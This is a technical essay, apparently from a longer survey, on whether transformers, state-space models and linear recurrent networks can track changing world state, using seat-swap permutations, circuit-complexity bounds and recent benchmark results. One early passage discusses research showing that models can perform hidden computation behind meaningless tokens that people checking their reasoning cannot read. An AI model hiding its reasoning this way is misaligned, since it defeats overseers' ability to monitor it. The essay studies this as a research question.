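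There are also reasons to count the written state as internal. A recurrent network passes a stored state from step to step, and nobody calls that state external. Merrill and Sabharwal suggest that a model can use each written token as "a kind of recurrent state". Some newer designs feed back a vector of numbers instead of a token, and it would be odd to call the same computation internal only when people can't read the state. The model both writes and reads the chain, and many products don't show it to the user. The activations must also represent the current seating during each pass, since the network has just read it and is about to change it.

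Whether state written in reasoning tokens counts as internal depends largely on where we draw the boundary of the system. If the system includes the loop that feeds tokens back in, the state is internal and the bound on a single pass doesn't limit it. But we can't use this wider boundary in the argument from prediction, which starts from how well models predict ordinary text. During standard pretraining, a model predicts each next word in one pass over the text so far, without writing notes first. Success with a chain of reasoning tokens therefore shows that a model can repeatedly apply a general rule for what a swap does, but not that it had already worked out who was where when it predicted the next word without a chain.

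Where the state is kept also matters for people who want to check a model's reasoning. Pfau and colleagues worry that models could carry out hidden computations behind meaningless tokens, and their experiments show that this is possible for work that can run in parallel. For long computations where each step depends on the previous one, the depth theorem of He and colleagues implies that the intermediate results must pass through the tokens, though not necessarily in a form people can understand.

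## Architectures that carry a state forward

A recurrent network carries the seating from one step to the next in a stored vector, its state, whereas a model that writes each seating down carries it in its own text. At every token, the network computes a new state from the old state and the token, so the number of consecutive steps grows with the length of the story, even if the network has only one layer.

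### One update per trade

Merrill and colleagues write a simple version of the classical design as

$$h_i = \mathrm{sgn}(A h_{i-1} + B x_i),$$

where $h_i$ is the state after token $i$, $x_i$ is the vector for that token, and sgn reduces each entry to one of two values, on or off. They prove that one such layer can recognize any regular language, including the word problem of $S_5$.

A small network that follows Ana shows how the standard construction works. It has 50 units, one for each combination of a seat and a trade. The unit for "seat 3, trade 3 and 5" switches on exactly when Ana is in seat 3 and the current trade is between seats 3 and 5. It receives 1 if the unit that was on at the previous step stands for a combination that leaves Ana in seat 3, and another 1 if the current token is the right trade, and it switches on if the total reaches 2. In the seat story, the first trade switches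 on "seat 1, trade 1 and 3", which means Ana is now in seat 3. At the second trade, only "seat 3, trade 3 and 5" receives both inputs. The same weights work for stories of any length. Following all five people takes 1,200 units.

This network is slow to train because it can't process trade 500 until it has finished trade 499, whereas a transformer processes every position of a training text at once. The tree method avoids this wait by merging neighboring updates before the state is known, but it needs a compact description of the combined effect of two updates. For a general nonlinear network, the only description may be a table with an entry for every possible state, and 64 on-off units have $2^{64}$ possible states.

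### Why S4 and Mamba fall short

State-space models, such as S4 and Mamba, remove the nonlinearity from the update:

$$h_i = A_i h_{i-1} + B_i x_i.$$

Two updates in a row then combine into one of the same form, because

$$h_2 = A_2 A_1 h_0 + (A_2 B_1 x_1 + B_2 x_2).$$

Training can therefore merge updates in parallel. S4 uses the same matrix $A$ at every token. Mamba's matrix depends on the token but is always diagonal, so it multiplies each entry of the state by its own number and never mixes entries.

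Merrill and colleagues proved in 2024 that state-space models such as S4 and Mamba have the same limit as transformers, though many researchers had expected them to track state better because they look recurrent. If we unroll the recurrence, the state is a sum with one term per earlier token, and each term contains the product of all the matrices that came after that token. In S4 this product is a power of one fixed matrix. In Mamba it is ordinary multiplication, done separately for each entry. Constant-depth threshold circuits can compute both kinds of product and add the terms, so each layer is in TC0, and so is any fixed number of layers. The same holds for a stack that alternates Mamba layers with attention layers. The proof assumes logarithmic precision and that rounding doesn't make the unrolled sum differ from the step-by-step result.

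Mamba applies nonlinear functions only to a layer's output, outside the recurrence. An earlier proof that linear state-space models can simulate any recurrent network allowed unlimited depth, so it doesn't contradict the result.

Merrill and colleagues also trained models on three groups with 60 elements each: $A_5$, the solvable group $A_4 \times \mathbb{Z}_5$ and the commutative group $\mathbb{Z}_{60}$. The models had to give the running product at every position. For each sequence length, the researchers looked for the smallest number of layers that gave more than 90 percent accuracy. A classical recurrent network needed one layer at every length tested. On both noncommutative groups, transformers, S4 and Mamba needed more layers as sequences got longer, and the transformer always needed at least as many as the other two.

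The bound predicts this growth for $A_5$ but not for $A_4 \times \mathbb{Z}_5$. Merrill and colleagues considered that these architectures might be unable to express a constant-depth solution, or that training might fail to find one. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* has since ruled out the first explanation for transformers with idealized attention, but its construction uses eight layers for each prime factor of a solvable group's size. That makes 32 layers for $A_4 \times \mathbb{Z}_5$, whose size is $60 = 2 \times 2 \times 3 \times 5$.

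### A swap as a reflection

The "illusion" in the title of Merrill and colleagues' paper refers to S4, Mamba and similar designs, not to all linear recurrences. The paper also gives a remedy, which is to let the matrix applied at each step depend on the token in an arbitrary way, so that a token can swap two entries of the state. Multiplying a long sequence of such matrices is the five-seat problem, so no constant-depth threshold circuit can do it unless TC0 = NC1. But a tree of pairwise multiplications can do it in a number of rounds proportional to $\log n$. A single layer then involves more consecutive steps as the text gets longer, so the bound doesn't apply even though the number of layers is fixed. A one-layer model of this kind learned all three groups as well as the classical network did. Merrill and colleagues left open whether such models were practical at the scale of large language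 models, partly because long products of matrices can make training unstable.

The designs that followed use much cheaper matrices. In Gated DeltaNet, the state is a matrix $S_t$ that serves as a memory, and the update is

$$S_t = \alpha_t\,(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top)\,S_{t-1} + \beta_t k_t v_t^\top.$$

Here $k_t$ is a unit-length key, $v_t$ is the value to store under it, $\alpha_t$ controls how much the whole memory fades, and $\beta_t$ controls how strongly the update edits the entry for the key. The network computes all four from the current token. With $\beta_t = 1$ and no fading, the update replaces what the memory held under the key with the new value.

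The matrix $I - \beta k k^\top$ leaves every direction perpendicular to $k$ unchanged and multiplies the direction of $k$ by $1 - \beta$, so its eigenvalues are 1 and $1 - \beta$. $\beta$ usually ranges from 0 to 1, so the state can shrink along $k$ but not change sign. If $\beta$ can go up to 2, the second eigenvalue can reach −1, which makes the matrix a reflection.

A seat swap is a reflection of this kind. Number the people from Ana = 1 to Eli = 5, so the starting state is $h = (1, 2, 3, 4, 5)$. For the trade between seats 1 and 3, take the key that points along the difference between those seats, $k = (1, 0, -1, 0, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, and write nothing new. Then

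$$(I - \beta k k^\top)\,h = (1+\beta,\; 2,\; 3-\beta,\; 4,\; 5).$$

With $\beta = 2$ this is $(3, 2, 1, 4, 5)$, which puts Chloe in seat 1 and Ana in seat 3. With $\beta = 1$ both seats contain 2, the average of 1 and 3, and the state no longer shows who was where. The other three trades in the story are also reflections, and applying them gives $(3, 5, 4, 2, 1)$, which is the order Chloe, Eli, Dev, Ben, Ana.

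In *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues*, Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024) showed that a finite-precision linear recurrent network can't track even a light switch if the eigenvalues of its state matrices are all zero or positive. If someone flips the switch at every step, the same matrix acts on the state each time. The state either settles down or keeps growing, and after enough steps the network can't distinguish odd counts from even ones. With a multiplier of −1, a single number can track the switch by changing sign at each flip. In their experiments, diagonal networks were trained on sequences of up to 40 bits and tested on sequences of 40 to 256 bits. Allowing negative multipliers raised their accuracy from chance to perfect.

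The impossibility proof assumes exact multiplication. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy* constructs a Gated DeltaNet with $\beta$ at most 1 that tracks a light switch by exploiting rounding, so the narrow range doesn't strictly rule this out on real hardware.

One reflection can swap only two objects, while a general permutation of five can take four swaps. *DeltaProduct* (2025) therefore applies several reflections per token. With four, a single layer can carry out any permutation of five objects in one update. Another option is to use more layers. According to a result cited in *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy*, a Gated DeltaNet with $\beta$ up to 2 can solve the word problem of every finite group, even with a fixed number of bits per number. *Complex KDA* (2026) adds rotations to Kimi Delta Attention, a relative of Gated DeltaNet, and proves that three of the resulting layers are enough for any finite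 group.

These networks remain fast to train. For example, Gated DeltaNet-2, a successor from NVIDIA, divides a text into chunks of 64 tokens, processes each chunk with large matrix products and passes the state from one chunk to the next. It therefore carries the state through a text of 4,096 tokens in 64 consecutive steps instead of 4,096.

### Recent tests on permutations

A network that can express swaps may not learn them well. In *Gated DeltaNet-2*, Hatamizadeh, Choi and Kautz (2026) trained several linear recurrent networks on sequences of 128 permutations and tested them on sequences of 512. The table gives the average accuracy over three runs, in percent.

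| Model | $S_3$ | $S_4$ | $A_5$ | $S_5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 16.7 | 4.2 | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| Mamba-3 | 29.1 | 7.2 | 2.4 | 1.0 |
| Gated DeltaNet, $\beta$ up to 2 | 45.0 | 12.0 | 3.8 | 1.3 |
| Kimi Delta Attention, $\beta$ up to 2 | 52.4 | 15.8 | 5.0 | 1.5 |
| Gated DeltaNet-2, range up to 1 | 18.3 | 4.5 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| Gated DeltaNet-2, range up to 2 | 74.2 | 28.6 | 9.7 | 2.8 |

The wider range matters, since Gated DeltaNet-2 scored near chance without it. But even the best model got only 2.8 percent right on $S_5$. Circuit complexity can't explain this, because the theorem about Gated DeltaNet shows that suitable weights exist, and the models also made many mistakes on permutations of three and four objects, whose groups are solvable. Part of the reason may be that each permutation was a single token. A layer that makes one reflection per token can't carry out most permutations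 of five objects by itself, so the network has to learn to split each one across several layers.

Other linear designs do much better on $A_5$. *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (2026) cites structured variants that solve it almost perfectly, and argues that the task has become less useful for comparing new recurrent designs.

*Tasklets* (Zuhri, Nwadike and colleagues, November 2026) compared 24 architectures on 16 small tasks, including sequences of 128 permutations from $A_5$. The models had at most about 214,000 parameters, and an answer counted only if every running product in the sequence was right. Attention models and linear recurrent networks scored near zero, while two classical nonlinear designs, the LSTM and the GRU, did substantially better. These results provide little evidence about reflections, because negative eigenvalues were turned off in the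 gated version of DeltaProduct, and the listed settings don't turn them on for any other linear network. The linear networks and attention models also scored near zero on addition modulo 10, which doesn't require composing permutations.

*Tasklets* also shows that the classical design has a weakness besides slow training. The LSTM and the GRU struggled to look up facts from earlier text and to copy that text, both of which attention does well. This is one reason to combine recurrent and attention layers in a hybrid.

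### Code that sometimes prints its state

Most of these experiments give the network the correct state at every step, which ordinary text does not do. In *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026) came closer to normal training. Their networks learned to predict the next token in synthetic Python sessions, where commands rearrange the values of variables and an occasional print statement shows part of the current state.

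They first continued training Qwen3-0.6B, a small pretrained transformer, on sessions of 64 commands with five variables. When each command swapped two variables, accuracy fell quickly as print statements became rarer. When commands could rearrange all five at once, the model didn't learn the task even with a print statement after every command.

Siems and colleagues then trained three networks with 280 million parameters from scratch: a transformer and two DeltaNets, one with $\beta$ up to 1 and one with $\beta$ up to 2. DeltaNet is Gated DeltaNet without the fading factor. Training sessions had 8 to 64 commands. Only the DeltaNet with $\beta$ up to 2 learned to track the variables reliably, and it still worked on sessions of 128 commands where print statements were half as frequent as the lowest frequency in training. It makes one reflection per token, like the Gated DeltaNet in the NVIDIA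 experiment, but a Python command takes several tokens and so allows several reflections, which probably makes rearranging five variables much easier.

They also found that the network does the tracking in one head of layer 12, where $\beta$ was almost always close to 2. Accuracy dropped sharply when they gradually reduced its range back to 1, but doing the same to any other head in that layer made no difference. This is good evidence that the network updates a stored state after each command and uses it. The evidence that pretrained transformers do this is much weaker.

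The success depends on seeing every update. Real code contains lines like "if random() < 0.5, swap a and b", and a reader who doesn't know the outcome has to track probabilities. Suppose a coin toss decides whether Ben in seat 2 and Chloe in seat 3 trade places, and the text then says that Ben is in seat 2. Chloe must be in seat 3, so the probability that she is there should go from one half back to 1. A linear update can't make this change, because it requires dividing by the total probability of the remaining possibilities, which depends on the state.

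A linear network can postpone the division until it reads out an answer. Until then, the number it stores for Chloe remains one half, and it halves again each time the coin toss and the announcement about Ben are repeated. The smallest positive number in the standard 32-bit format is $2^{-149}$, so after about 150 rounds the stored number becomes zero and the information about Chloe is lost. A nonlinear network can avoid this by dividing at every step.

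Siems and colleagues conclude that linear networks can be worse than nonlinear ones when updates are partly hidden. Their argument uses sequences constructed to cause problems for two natural ways of storing the probabilities. It doesn't show that other ways would fail, or how often trained networks fail. If the text regularly gives everyone's location, the stored probabilities recover and the problem doesn't arise.

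### Loops and hidden vectors

A transformer can also gain depth by reusing its layers. In 2025, Nikunj Saunshi and colleagues studied transformers that repeat one block of layers, and Jonas Geiping and colleagues trained a language model that can repeat its middle layers a variable number of times before producing each token. Shibo Hao and colleagues had earlier trained a model to reason in hidden vectors. It feeds its last layer's output back in as the next input instead of turning it into a written token.

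The bound still applies unless the number of repetitions grows with the length of the story. A block of eight layers repeated ten times is an 80-layer network in which some layers share weights.

How fast the number has to grow depends on where the extra computation happens. A loop over the whole text can do one round of the tree method per pass, so a number of loops proportional to $\log n$ is enough. Hidden vectors added after the story extend the computation at only one new position at a time. With the obvious method, each vector holds the seating after a few more trades, so the number of vectors grows almost in proportion to the story's length, as it does for written tokens.

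A transformer can also feed a vector forward at every token of the text, which makes it a true recurrent network. *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* does this by passing the model's predicted probabilities at each position to the next. Trained on sequences of 1 to 16 permutations of five objects, this network solved every length in that range without more layers than an ordinary transformer. The drawback is again that training has to go through the tokens in order. To reduce this problem, the researchers also trained a second network in parallel, using the first as its teacher.

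### What deployed models can carry forward

In 2026, Hatamizadeh and colleagues still describe the transformer as the dominant design for large language models. Hybrids that combine recurrent layers with a smaller number of full-attention layers are also common, and include NVIDIA's Nemotron models, AI21's Jamba and Kimi K3. Developers of closed models often don't publish the architecture.

The bound on a single forward pass applies in full to pure transformers and to hybrids of attention and Mamba layers. For other hybrids, whether it applies depends on details such as the range of $\beta$, so calling a model "recurrent" doesn't establish whether it can track the five seats at every length. If a model's layers can make reflections, circuit complexity is no longer an argument against the claim that it tracks world state exactly, but we would still have to test whether it does.

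Some evidence suggests that pretraining doesn't teach this skill even to models that could express it. Olmo-3-Hybrid, which has 7 billion parameters and $\beta$ up to 2, did no better than chance on the hardest level of *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy* at any length. But much smaller networks with the same kind of layer learned that level when trained on it directly.

Ordinary text may provide too little reason to learn state tracking. Hatamizadeh and colleagues trained versions of Gated DeltaNet-2 with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text. Perplexity on Wikipedia articles was 15.90 with the narrow range and 15.95 with the wide range. In the permutation experiments, however, a network with the narrow range stayed close to guessing even after direct training. Evidently, a design that is bad at learning to follow swaps can predict ordinary prose about as well as one that is better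 at it. This counts against the premise that only a system that holds the world state can predict text well, at least for states that require composing many swaps. Code and mathematics may be different, since Grazzi and colleagues found that the wider range improved a DeltaNet's predictions on both.

Researchers could repeat Siems and colleagues' test on hybrids that have public weights and allow $\beta$ to exceed 1. They would cap $\beta$ at 1 in one head at a time and see whether the model's answers about swaps get worse.

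## How often ordinary text needs long chains of composition

A network that is bad at following swaps may still predict prose well because prose rarely requires it. Most text states a fact once, such as a character's birthplace, or replaces it outright, as when someone paints a door green. It also repeats whatever matters. With a sentence like "Dev, still in seat 3, raised his hand", the reader doesn't have to work through the earlier swaps. If nearly all text is like this, a shallow predictor makes few mistakes, and the limit on composing permutations matters little for the situations people write about.

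Whether this is right depends on what kinds of updates text contains and how many of them a reader has to combine before the result appears in the text.

### Four kinds of update

The table gives code examples for the four levels of update in *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models*. The last column shows which fixed-depth transformers can handle every task at that level, for sequences of any length.

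| Level | Code | What a tracker needs | Transformers that can express it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write once | `let x = 4` | a memory that never changes once set | softmax attention, fixed precision |
| Overwrite by value | `x = 4`, later `x = 2` | a memory that holds the last value written | idealized attention, log precision |
| Update by self-reference | `x = x + 5` | a counter modulo a fixed number | idealized attention, log precision |
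| Exchange by reference | `(x, y) = (y, x)` | a group that may be nonsolvable | none, if TC0 ≠ NC1 |

An attention head only has to check whether a certain token occurs anywhere in the text if a value is written once, but it has to find the most recent write if later lines overwrite the value. The paper's construction gives every write the same score plus a small bonus that grows with its position, and the head selects the write with the highest total. The longer the text, the more bits it takes to keep the bonuses distinguishable. Softmax attention with extra precision only for its sums can handle some tasks at this level, but not all.

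To add numbers modulo a prime $p$, the attention heads count how often each number from 1 to $p-1$ has occurred so far. The next layers reduce each count modulo $p$, multiply it by the number counted and add up the results. It is not yet known whether ordinary softmax attention with log precision can do the same for all solvable groups.

In an exchange, the new value of one variable depends on what another currently holds. Exchanges among five or more variables generate a nonsolvable group, so this is the only level affected by the conjecture that TC0 and NC1 differ.

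The form of the code doesn't always reveal the level. A program that tracks only Ana needs one variable, her seat number. A trade between seats 3 and 5 changes 3 to 5 and 5 to 3, and leaves any other value unchanged. Each update depends only on the variable's old value, as in `x = x + 5`, but together the trades generate $S_5$. The self-reference level covers additions, but not every function of a variable's old value.

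### StateBench

The same paper introduces StateBench, a benchmark with problems at all four levels. Each problem begins as a sequence at the exchange level, which mixes swaps with overwrites. The easier versions replace each swap with an addition that gives the same value, or with a plain overwrite. In the write-once version, every assignment repeats the variable's initial value. The versions therefore have the same number of variables, with updates in the same positions, so differences in accuracy should come from the kind of update.

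The problems have 2, 4, 8 or 16 variables and up to 64,000 assignments, and the longest are nearly a million tokens. Each comes in six formats, including code, spreadsheet cells, painted cubes and people moving between rooms. A model can either write out the final state or choose it from five candidates.

The researchers trained networks with 275 million parameters on sequences of 8 to 256 assignments and tested them on sequences up to 250 times longer. They also tested pretrained models, including two 7-billion-parameter Olmo-3 models, and four frontier models: Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

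| Level | Transformers trained on the task | Gated DeltaNets trained on the task | Olmo-3, 7 billion parameters | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write once | learn it, but make errors on longer sequences | perfect on longer sequences too | good | good |
| Overwrite | learn it, but make errors on longer sequences | perfect on longer sequences too | about 90%, lower on long inputs | good |
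| Self-reference | learn it, but make errors on longer sequences | perfect on longer sequences too | not reliable | fall to chance on long inputs |
| Exchange | don't fully learn it | learn it, but make errors on longer sequences | chance at every length | fall to chance on long inputs |

Circuit complexity explains little of this. The trained transformers made errors on long write-once sequences, where one attention head is enough in theory. They stayed accurate up to about ten times the training length with rotary position encoding, a common way of representing each token's position. Without any position encoding, their accuracy fell as soon as sequences exceeded the training length. The Olmo models performed at chance at the exchange level even on short sequences, where depth can't be the obstacle. Some of the exchange problems don't involve a nonsolvable group, because they have only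 two or four variables. The scratch variable that the programs use for swapping doesn't change this, since each swap begins by overwriting it.

The pretrained models' accuracy depended heavily on format. Small models were almost perfect on write-once problems in the format of an existing long-context test, but close to chance when the same problems described spreadsheet cells. The Olmo figures above are for the model's best format.

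The frontier models had to write out the final state. Their accuracy on self-reference and exchange fell to chance once inputs reached between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens, or very roughly 400 to 4,000 assignments, judging by the benchmark's token counts. This is compatible with Lee's finding that Claude Opus 5.5 could follow 1,000 room swaps with written reasoning. The models failed on additions in the same range as on swaps, so they are probably not limited by the special difficulty of permuting five objects.

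### When almost nothing changes

A shallow circuit can do very well even at the exchange level if most updates change nothing. The sequences that He and colleagues considered almost never have more than three steps that move anybody, so the circuit can find those steps by counting and look up their product in a table. If a sequence of length $n$ has more than three such steps with probability at most $2^{-n}$, the circuit is right with probability at least $1 - 2^{-n}$, although the task is still inherently serial.

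The same method works for any fixed number of real moves, and even for a number that grows slowly with the length of the text. If a text of $n$ steps has $\log_2 n$ real moves, the table needs about $n^{5.9}$ entries, which is still polynomial. For a text of a million steps, that allows about 20 moves.

But a shallow circuit can fail even when moves are rare. Suppose one step in a hundred rearranges people at random. A text with $n$ steps then contains about $n/100$ moves, and combining them is just as hard as it would be without the uneventful steps. On long enough texts, a shallow circuit does no better than guessing. The result from He and colleagues applies only if the number of moves stays small however long the text gets, which isn't true of a long novel whose characters keep moving about.

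Repetition helps more. Suppose that after each move there is a probability $q$ that the text gives the full seating again. A circuit can find the latest restatement and combine only the moves after it. The probability that more than $k$ moves have happened since then is at most $(1-q)^k$. If the text restates the seating once every 20 moves on average, a circuit that can combine 100 moves fails at most

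$$0.95^{100} \approx 0.6\%$$

of the time, whatever the length of the story. A question about one person doesn't even need a full restatement, because the reader can start from the last sentence that says where that person was.

### What measurements of real text show

The suggestion that ordinary text rarely needs long chains therefore means that, when the next word depends on the state, a reader usually has to combine only a few updates since the text last stated the answer. None of the studies below counts these updates in stories, dialogue or code, so the available evidence is indirect. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy* calls it "an open question" where natural data requires more than writing and overwriting.

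Vakilian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Short-Context Dominance*, measured how much preceding text a model needs to predict the next token in stories, news, Wikipedia articles, government reports, meeting transcripts and book chapters. They gave three open models the last 32 tokens, then added earlier text until the model confidently predicted the actual next token. In documents with thousands of tokens, the last 96 tokens were enough in 75 to 80 percent of cases.

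Vakilian and colleagues' result supports the idea that most prediction is local, but it has two weaknesses as evidence about world state. They included only cases that the model got right with confidence, which excludes any where it had lost track of the situation. The distance back to the relevant text also doesn't show how many steps the model must compose. Ninety-six tokens can describe about nine seat trades, while recalling a name from 5,000 tokens ago may take a single lookup. The models also needed more context when the test was whether they gave similar probabilities to all likely next tokens, instead of whether they picked the right one.

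In *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data*, Johnson, Ash and colleagues (2026) rated about 13 million three-sentence passages from Dolma, an open 3-trillion-token collection of training text. One rating, from 1 to 5, measured how central a change in a character's condition was to the passage. Scores clustered near 1, although the sample deliberately included a larger share of narrative than the full collection. Only 35 percent of passages had two or more events. Most web text evidently contains little for a reader to track. However, three sentences can't show a chain that runs across a chapter, and the rating covers changes like falling ill or going bankrupt as well as physical ones.

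*Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* (2026) gives a hint about whole novels. It describes a system that writes books of 100,000 words. The model writes each chapter from an outline and a short record of the story so far, without seeing the earlier chapters. After each chapter, it replaces outdated character descriptions in the record, adds important events and deletes plot requirements the chapter has fulfilled. At the end, the record holds about a dozen characters and fewer than ten open requirements.

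A writer can apparently plot a novel by keeping a small record and occasionally overwriting it. But a system that works this way could hardly produce a plot that needed anything else, and human authors may write such plots. Even a small state can still be hard to track. The seating of five people, for example, fits in seven bits, but following it as people repeatedly swap seats can take a long chain of composition.

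Tests of entity tracking can't tell us how often ordinary text needs long chains of composition, because researchers write the stories for the test. The influential 2023 test by Kim and Schuster uses stories about moving objects between boxes. Drożdż and Heilbron aimed for more natural stories, but they too used templates, filled from lists of six names, twelve objects and four locations.

Chains of possessives are an everyday construction that does require composition. To find "Ann's child's enemy", a reader has to identify Ann's child first and then that person's enemy. Paperno (2022) studied such phrases in *On Learning Interpreted Languages with Recurrent Models*, using small worlds of four people, each with exactly one friend, one enemy, one parent and one child. Each of these words then acts as a permutation of the people, so working out who a long phrase refers to is a word problem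 in a permutation group. The permutations of four people form a solvable group, but with six people, relations like these can generate all 720 permutations, and the problem becomes as hard as following Ana.

People seldom nest possessives, at least when talking to children. In CHILDES, a database of conversations with young children, 3.1 million English utterances by caregivers contain only 107 nested possessives, or about one per 29,000 utterances. Seventy-five of these follow the pattern "Sue's baby's name", which takes two lookups.

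### Code, games and logs

Code is a more promising place to look for long chains. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy* argues that understanding much real source code takes more state tracking than current models can do. The argument relies on a measure called sensitivity, the share of program steps at which changing a variable's value could change the final output.

Overwriting keeps sensitivity low because it erases the effects of earlier changes. Median sensitivity in StateBench is 0.08 for both write-once and overwrite problems, but 0.76 for self-reference and 0.75 for exchange. Among Python functions from CruxEval, a test of code understanding, many had very low sensitivity, many had very high sensitivity, and the rest fell in between. In theory, sensitivity grows in proportion to a sequence's length only when overwriting alone can't express the updates, so the functions with high sensitivity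 seem to belong to the upper two levels.

The CruxEval result is good evidence that much code needs more than overwriting, but not that it needs exchanges. A loop that adds up a list has very high sensitivity, since changing the running total at any step changes the result. But additions commute, and a shallow circuit can handle them modulo any fixed number. The medians for self-reference and exchange are nearly identical, which shows that the measure can't distinguish them. The result therefore doesn't establish that real code exceeds what a fixed-depth transformer can express.

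Still, exchanges are easy to find in the text that people now give to language models. Many sorting programs work by swapping items in a list. Merrill and colleagues proved that a chess record that lists only each move's starting and target squares can encode any sequence of seat trades. An AI agent working on a software project may rename one file, give its old name to another, and refer to both hundreds of steps later. Logs of such work don't always repeat which file is which.

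Even when a task involves many updates, an agent can often look up the current state instead of working it out. For example, it can list the files in a folder or print a variable, and later steps can read the output in the log. Whether a model needs long chains of composition for such work therefore depends on how often the log shows the state, and we can't infer that from the number of updates.

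Frequency is also a poor guide to importance. If a coding agent confuses the current version of a file with the old one and deletes the wrong file, the damage is the same however rare the situation is. Such mistakes barely change average loss. A user deciding whether to trust a model with a 2,000-step log learns little from the fact that most web pages have no such logs.

### Little need means little practice

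Using this suggestion to defend the claim that models track world state also weakens that claim. If text rarely requires long chains of composition, the circuit bound matters less for prediction, but training also does little to teach models such chains, so there is less reason to think they have learned this kind of tracking at all.

Vakilian and colleagues give some evidence that training on mostly local text leads models to underuse distant text. Their method detects when the next token depends on distant text and then raises the probability of the tokens that the distant text makes more likely. This improved several models' answers to questions about long documents. The models had evidently taken in the relevant information but gave it too little weight, perhaps because the last few sentences were usually enough to predict the next token in their training text.

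Paperno shows that a model can need many examples to learn composition. An LSTM learned the names, all the phrases with one relation, such as "Ann's child", and some of the phrases with two. Its accuracy on the other two-relation phrases depended heavily on how many two-relation phrases it had already seen.

| Share of two-relation phrases in training | Accuracy on unseen ones |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
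| 20% | 61% |
| 40% | 76% |
| 60% | 89% |
| 80% | 98% |

Even with plenty of examples, the networks needed to see short phrases before longer ones. LSTMs and similar networks trained in this order got about 90 percent of new phrases right. Without it, they scored close to the 25 percent that guessing among four people would give.

Word order mattered too. The same networks failed on phrases like "the enemy of the child of Ann", and mostly answered as if only the last few words were there. In "Ann's child's enemy", the network can track one person at a time, so with four people it needs four states. In the reversed order, the starting person comes last, so until then the network has to store a mapping from each possible starting person to the person the relations lead to. There are $4^4 = 256$ such mappings, and the training data can't cover them all.

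However, a learner may not need long chains to learn to compose. LSTMs trained on phrases with at most two relations got 99 percent right with three relations and 98 percent with four, though only 77 percent with six. If short chains are common in ordinary text, they might teach a rule that also works for long ones. Children seem to need even less exposure, since English-speaking four-year-olds can understand and produce nested possessives although they rarely hear any. Transformers are less promising, since in Ebrahimi and colleagues' experiments, training at one length did little to improve their performance at another.

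The success of frontier models on long sequences of swaps doesn't show what ordinary text teaches, because those models wrote out their reasoning and their developers train them on far more than predicting the next word of web pages. The Olmo-3 models in StateBench are closer to the case the prediction argument describes. Their developers pretrained them on Dolma, the collection in which Johnson and colleagues found few changes of state. The models did well on facts written once, fairly well on facts that later text replaces, and no better than chance on swaps.

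That pattern fits a narrower claim, that models learn to track the kinds of state often needed to predict text, such as where someone was last seen or what color a door is now. Ordinary text provides many examples to learn this from, and a shallow network can do it. But on this narrower claim, accurate prediction of ordinary text is not evidence that a model can track who is in seat 3 after forty trades.
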